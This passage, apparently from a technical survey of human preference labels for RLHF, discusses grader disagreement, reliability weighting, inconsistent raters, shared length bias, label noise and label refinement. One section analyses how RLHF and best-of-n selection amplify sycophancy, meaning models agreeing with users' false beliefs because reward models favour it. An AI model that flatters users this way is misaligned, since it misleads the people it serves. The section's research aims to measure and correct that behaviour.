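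## Disagreement, shared bias and other errors that a reliability score misses

Human gold labels can reveal a mistake that AI judges share, but only if the pair being compared has a right answer. Every weighting scheme described so far assumes that each pair has one and that graders differ only in how often they find it. In practice, a grader can also get a low reliability score because they have unusual tastes or no settled view, and a high score because they make the same mistakes as everyone else.

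### Why graders disagree

*Diverging Preferences* lists causes of disagreement based on a reading of 100 contested pairs each from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then classified another 50 from each dataset. The table gives the most common causes, and a pair can have more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How long or detailed the answer should be | 38% | 44% |
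| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
| Whether an answer is safe | 16% | 0% |
| Errors that some graders missed or minded less | 14% | 24% |

The shares are approximate because the three researchers' classifications agreed only moderately (kappa just under 0.6). Still, only the last row clearly fits the idea that one answer is right and some graders missed it.

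Reward models mostly score contested pairs like agreed ones. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores from 1 to 5, scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when graders agreed on a winner and 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite answers. An AI judge named a winner for 76% of the strongly contested MultiPref pairs and 73% of the agreed ones.

The Bradley–Terry model has only one number for each pair, the gap between the two scores, so it can't show whether people disagree with each other. A gap of 0.85 means a 70% preference for A, which could mean that each person has a 70% chance of choosing A, or that 70% of people always choose A and the rest never do.

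### How a minority comes to look unreliable

Suppose a fifth of the pairs are about detail and the rest are about facts. On the pairs about detail, 70% of graders always prefer the detailed answer and 30% always prefer the brief one. On the factual pairs, every grader is right 90% of the time. If the developer scores each grader against the majority verdict of a large group, a grader who likes detail matches the majority on 92% of pairs (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.9), while one who likes brevity matches it on 72% (0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.9).

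With weights proportional to 1 − 2e, where e is the apparent error rate, majority graders get 0.84 and minority graders get 0.44. On pairs about detail, the minority supplies 30% of the labels but only 18% of the weight, so the reward model learns that 82% of people want detail. The minority's factual labels also count for about half as much as the majority's, although they are just as accurate.

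If half of the pairs are about detail, the reliabilities become 95% and 45%. The minority's weight is then negative, so each vote for brevity counts as a vote for detail. A method that allows negative trust, like that of Hosseini and colleagues, could reverse the votes of people who reported their own preferences correctly. Estimating reliability separately for each subject would protect their factual labels, but their reliability on detail would then be zero.

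Huang and colleagues, by contrast, treat pairs that graders disagree on as unreliable supervision, and RGPO gives those pairs less weight. Down-weighting makes sense when some graders have missed an error, but when the question is one of taste, it's better to keep the disagreement in the data.

### Keeping more than one view

A reward model can keep the split between graders by predicting a distribution of rewards for each answer. *Diverging Preferences* trains a reward model to output a mean and a variance, so the difference between two answers' rewards is a random quantity. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one up to 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a strong preference. Training matches the probabilities of these three outcomes to the spread of the graders' labels.

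On MultiPref, this model predicted individual labels as well as a Bradley–Terry model (66.4% against 66.3%). It was better at finding contested pairs, but not by enough to rely on. Given one strongly contested pair and one that graders agreed on, it ranked the contested pair as more divisive about 62% of the time, compared with 46% for Bradley–Terry and 50% by chance. Training it also takes several labels per pair, which most datasets don't have.

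*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) represents preferences as a set of reward functions. If 70% of people prefer the more detailed of two answers, about 70% of the reward functions should too, and each function can be used to train a separate language model. The method doesn't require knowing which group a grader belongs to. This helps because people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and small groups may not provide enough data. Twenty groups sharing 10,000 labels would average only 500 each.

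Someone then has to decide which model serves which user. A set of reward functions can also preserve mistakes, because the labels don't show which preferences are legitimate. If 30% of crowd workers prefer an answer with the wrong dose because it looks thorough, a calibrated set will keep that preference. *Selective Preference Aggregation* (Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun, 2025) proposes declining to rank options when people's preferences conflict, which avoids overruling anyone but leaves some pairs unranked.

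### Labels with no settled view behind them

All of these methods assume that a label expresses a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels don't, because people will answer a question even when they have no opinion on it. In other cases, they form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

The researchers propose four consistency tests. A developer can show a grader the same item later, the same content in different words, the same answers in a different order, or several items that depend on the same value. A grader with a settled view should respond consistently in all four.

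To see how often people are inconsistent, the researchers looked for cases where the same grader had scored two very similar items on a scale from 0 to 100. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of AI answers, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 cases. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, they differed by that much in 36% of 673 cases. Because these are scores, they don't directly show how often a grader's choice between two answers would change.

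Some raters were very inconsistent. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request worded differently. When two PluriHarms prompts meant the same thing, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 PRISM cases in which a person had scored identical answers inconsistently. They attributed 25 to the lack of any real preference, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, 4 to problems such as careless reading, and 1 to a genuine but unsettled view. But they separated the first two groups largely by content, on the grounds that a political question gives people a basis for a preference and a greeting doesn't. Their finding that every inconsistency on generic content reflected a missing preference therefore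 follows from how they defined the category.

A better model of random error could handle people with no opinion, since a flip rate of one half removes their influence, but it wouldn't handle the effects of wording, which a reward model can learn as if they were preferences. Removing inconsistent graders can also shift the ratings in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of graders gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, which is why dropping inconsistent graders changed so many majority verdicts. That doesn't show the consistent graders were right, and the researchers say whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves reward models is still an open question.

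Consistency tests can still help protect graders with minority preferences. In the example above, graders who preferred brevity matched the majority on 45% of pairs, which makes them look like guessers. Asking again about ten of the pairs about detail would distinguish them from guessers, because a guesser has a 0.1% chance of repeating all ten choices.

### Bias that every tier shares

Tests of consistency or agreement cannot catch a preference that all graders share and apply steadily. A common example is a preference for longer answers. *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) examined 14 preference datasets and 10 reward models, and found that human labels favoured longer answers and that the reward models learned to do the same.

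Another shared bias is a preference for answers that agree with the user. Suppose a user states a false belief, and crowd workers, specialists and AI judges each prefer the answer that agrees with it to the one that corrects it 55% of the time. Any weighted average of their labels is also 55%. Correcting for random error makes this worse. If 30% of the labels are random flips, the corrected preference is (0.55 − 0.3)/0.4, or 62.5%, because the correction restores the part of the bias that the flips had hidden.

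*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how training can magnify such a bias. In the idealised form of RLHF, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/τ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and τ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If every agreeing answer scores g points more than every correcting one, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(g/τ). The table applies this to a model that agrees with the false belief 30% of the time before training.

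| Price of drifting, τ | Agreement after training, 55% preference (g = 0.20) | Agreement after training, 62.5% preference (g = 0.51) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 34% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 54% | 85% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 99% |

Real rewards vary within each group, so the result depends on the average of e^(r/τ) over the agreeing answers and over the correcting answers. When τ is small, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can determine the result, even if correcting answers have a higher average reward.

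Shapira and colleagues measured this bias with factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models favoured correction on most of these prompts, but gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40%. The researchers then optimised for reward by having a language model write several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others.

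Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer endorses a false belief. In the simple case above, the penalty equals g, which keeps agreement at 30%. To apply it, the developer needs to detect both the false belief and the agreement. Shapira and colleagues didn't test their version of the penalty in training. They also conjecture that people are more biased when they label answers to their own prompts, because they may share the misconception in the question. If so, a tier of ordinary users could need a separate check for sycophancy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for a related problem, label bias caused by shifts in the graders' own state.

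### Reliability on each kind of comparison

A developer may be able to reduce a shared bias by knowing when graders fall back on it. Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan proposed this approach in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024) and developed it as RAPL in *Reliability-Aware Preference Learning for LLM Reward Models* (2025). They adjust the Bradley–Terry model for how well a grader's judgement is likely to match the grader's true preferences on each comparison.

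The scaled-sensitivity model shows how such an adjustment could work. Suppose a factual error should lower an answer's score by 2 points and length should have no effect. On familiar subjects, graders notice errors and ignore length. On unfamiliar ones, they miss errors and pick the longer answer 70% of the time. If each pair differs only in an error or only in length, and half the pairs come from each kind of subject, an ordinary reward model learns a penalty of only 0.80 for an error and a bonus of 0.41 for length. Setting the graders' sensitivity to zero on unfamiliar subjects restores the correct values, because the model then learns only from comparisons the graders could judge.

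In the 2024 experiments, the researchers chose a setting where graders were likely to be unreliable, and the adjusted preference models gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy than existing methods did. The result is promising, but the adjustment depends on a good estimate of where graders fail. In the example, a small positive sensitivity would be worse than zero if all the labels came from unfamiliar subjects. With β = 0.2, the model would convert a 70% preference for length into a gap of 0.85/0.2, or 4.2 points. The adjustment also can't help if graders favour length on every subject.

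*Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* goes further and models what the evaluator believes. If a crowd worker picks the long answer about a dose because they believe it is more accurate, the label is evidence that they value accuracy. This interpretation depends on knowing the belief, since a worker who simply likes long answers could give the same label.

### The same error rate with different effects

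Two graders with the same reliability can do very different amounts of damage, depending on which pairs they get wrong. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) compares random label flips with flips that depend on features of the recordings, using simulated walking and running robots and the label filter RIME. The table gives average scores over five runs when the flips were random and when they fell on the pairs whose predicted rewards were closest.

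| Labels flipped | Cheetah, random | Cheetah, closest pairs | Walker, random | Walker, closest pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 652 | 550 | 848 | 918 |
| 20% | 555 | 455 | 633 | 674 |
| 30% | 473 | 182 | 363 | 498 |
| 40% | 309 | 2 | 120 | 113 |

Flipping the closest pairs severely lowered scores for Cheetah but was mostly less harmful than random flips for Walker. These flips are harsher than ordinary difficulty with close calls. A grader who can't tell two recordings apart will still be right half the time, but here every label on the closest pairs was wrong. At the 10% error rate, non-random errors led to lower scores than random flips in 20 of 24 comparisons, which covered eight kinds of error on three robots.

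The researchers also report that RIME often did worse than methods with no filtering. At least one of three such methods beat it in 94% of cases on Cheetah, and in 63% and 56% of cases on the other two robots. If all four methods were equally good, at least one of the three would beat RIME 75% of the time, so the two lower figures are weak evidence against it.

Mistakes that depend on features can also be fairly harmless. A small vision-language model got 46% of its labels wrong when judging a pole-balancing task. On a scale where higher is better, the agent trained on those labels scored −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was flipped at random. Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical images, where the choice made little difference. Someone who saw only its reliability score of 54% would have thought its labels were almost worthless.

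### What an audit of HH-RLHF found

*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) investigates the causes of bad labels in HH-RLHF. It compares the dataset's labels with the preferences of eight reward models. It found that 7% of the labels matched the preferences of none of the models, 19% matched one to three, 37% matched four to seven, and 37% matched all eight.

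Three people then reviewed 160 pairs, 40 from each group, and explained their choices. They could also say that both answers were good or both were bad. The researchers identified six sources of unreliability, and how common each one was depended on what had made the label suspect.

| Source | No reward model agreed and reviewers reversed the label | Reviewers called both answers bad | Reviewers disagreed |
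| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain labelling mistake | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Question of personal taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Same criteria, different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both answers harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both answers false or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Reversing a label is the right fix only for plain mistakes. When both answers were harmful, the original graders had to pick one, and a more reliable grader would have had to do the same. Yeh and colleagues suggest adding a "both are bad" option, which would cost much less than hiring specialists.

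For existing data, they flipped the labels that no reward model supported. In the harmlessness data, they also removed pairs whose labels only one to three models supported, where both answers were often bad. They kept other disagreements because these might reflect real differences in preference. On 77 of 100 prompts, GPT-4o judged a model trained on the cleaned data to be at least as good as one trained on the original data. That figure includes ties, so two equally good models would also score above 50%. Accuracy at predicting labels rose from 72% to 83%, but each model was tested on its own version of the data, and the cleaned labels may have been easier to predict.

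The committee of reward models can't flag a mistake that it shares with the original graders.

### Using weak comparisons to repair demonstrations

Instead of optimising directly on unreliable comparisons, developers can use them to improve demonstrations, the example answers that a language model is usually trained to imitate before preference training. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) takes this approach.

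1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it didn't train on, so that it can't repeat answers it has memorised.
3. Ask a grader to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace the demonstration if the grader prefers the new answer, starting with the most confident choices and changing at most 15% of the dataset in a round.
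5. Repeat the process, then train a fresh model on the final demonstrations.

The method can work because a model trained on flawed demonstrations is often more accurate than the demonstrations. Suppose 40% of the demonstrations and 50% of the new answers are correct, independently of each other. The new answer then fixes a mistake in 30% of cases and introduces one in 20%. A grader who picks the correct answer 70% of the time would accept fixes in 21% of all cases and new mistakes in 6%. Without the 15% limit, accuracy would rise from 40% to 55%. In the researchers' experiments, replacing demonstrations without any comparisons made the model worse.

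Ye and colleagues used small models to write demonstrations and make comparisons for training larger ones on mathematics problems, database queries and following instructions safely. Label refinement beat DPO in all four settings they tried, and DPO gave little or no improvement over imitation alone. They explain that when comparisons are unreliable, DPO needs a large penalty for drifting from the starting model, but that penalty also stops it from correcting what the model learned from bad demonstrations.

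They also tested the method with human workers, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute for each comparison. Label refinement again improved the model more than DPO did, though the pattern suggested that the workers' comparisons were still fairly reliable.

These experiments used DPO, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning with a separate reward model would have failed too. The models are also old, and hurried workers differ from people who lack the knowledge to judge an answer. When the demonstrations and comparisons were both reliable, DPO worked well and refinement was unnecessary.

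Label refinement may limit how much training amplifies a shared bias, since the grader chooses between two existing answers and no model searches for the highest possible reward. But graders who always prefer the longer answer could still replace up to 15% of the demonstrations in each round with longer, less accurate ones.
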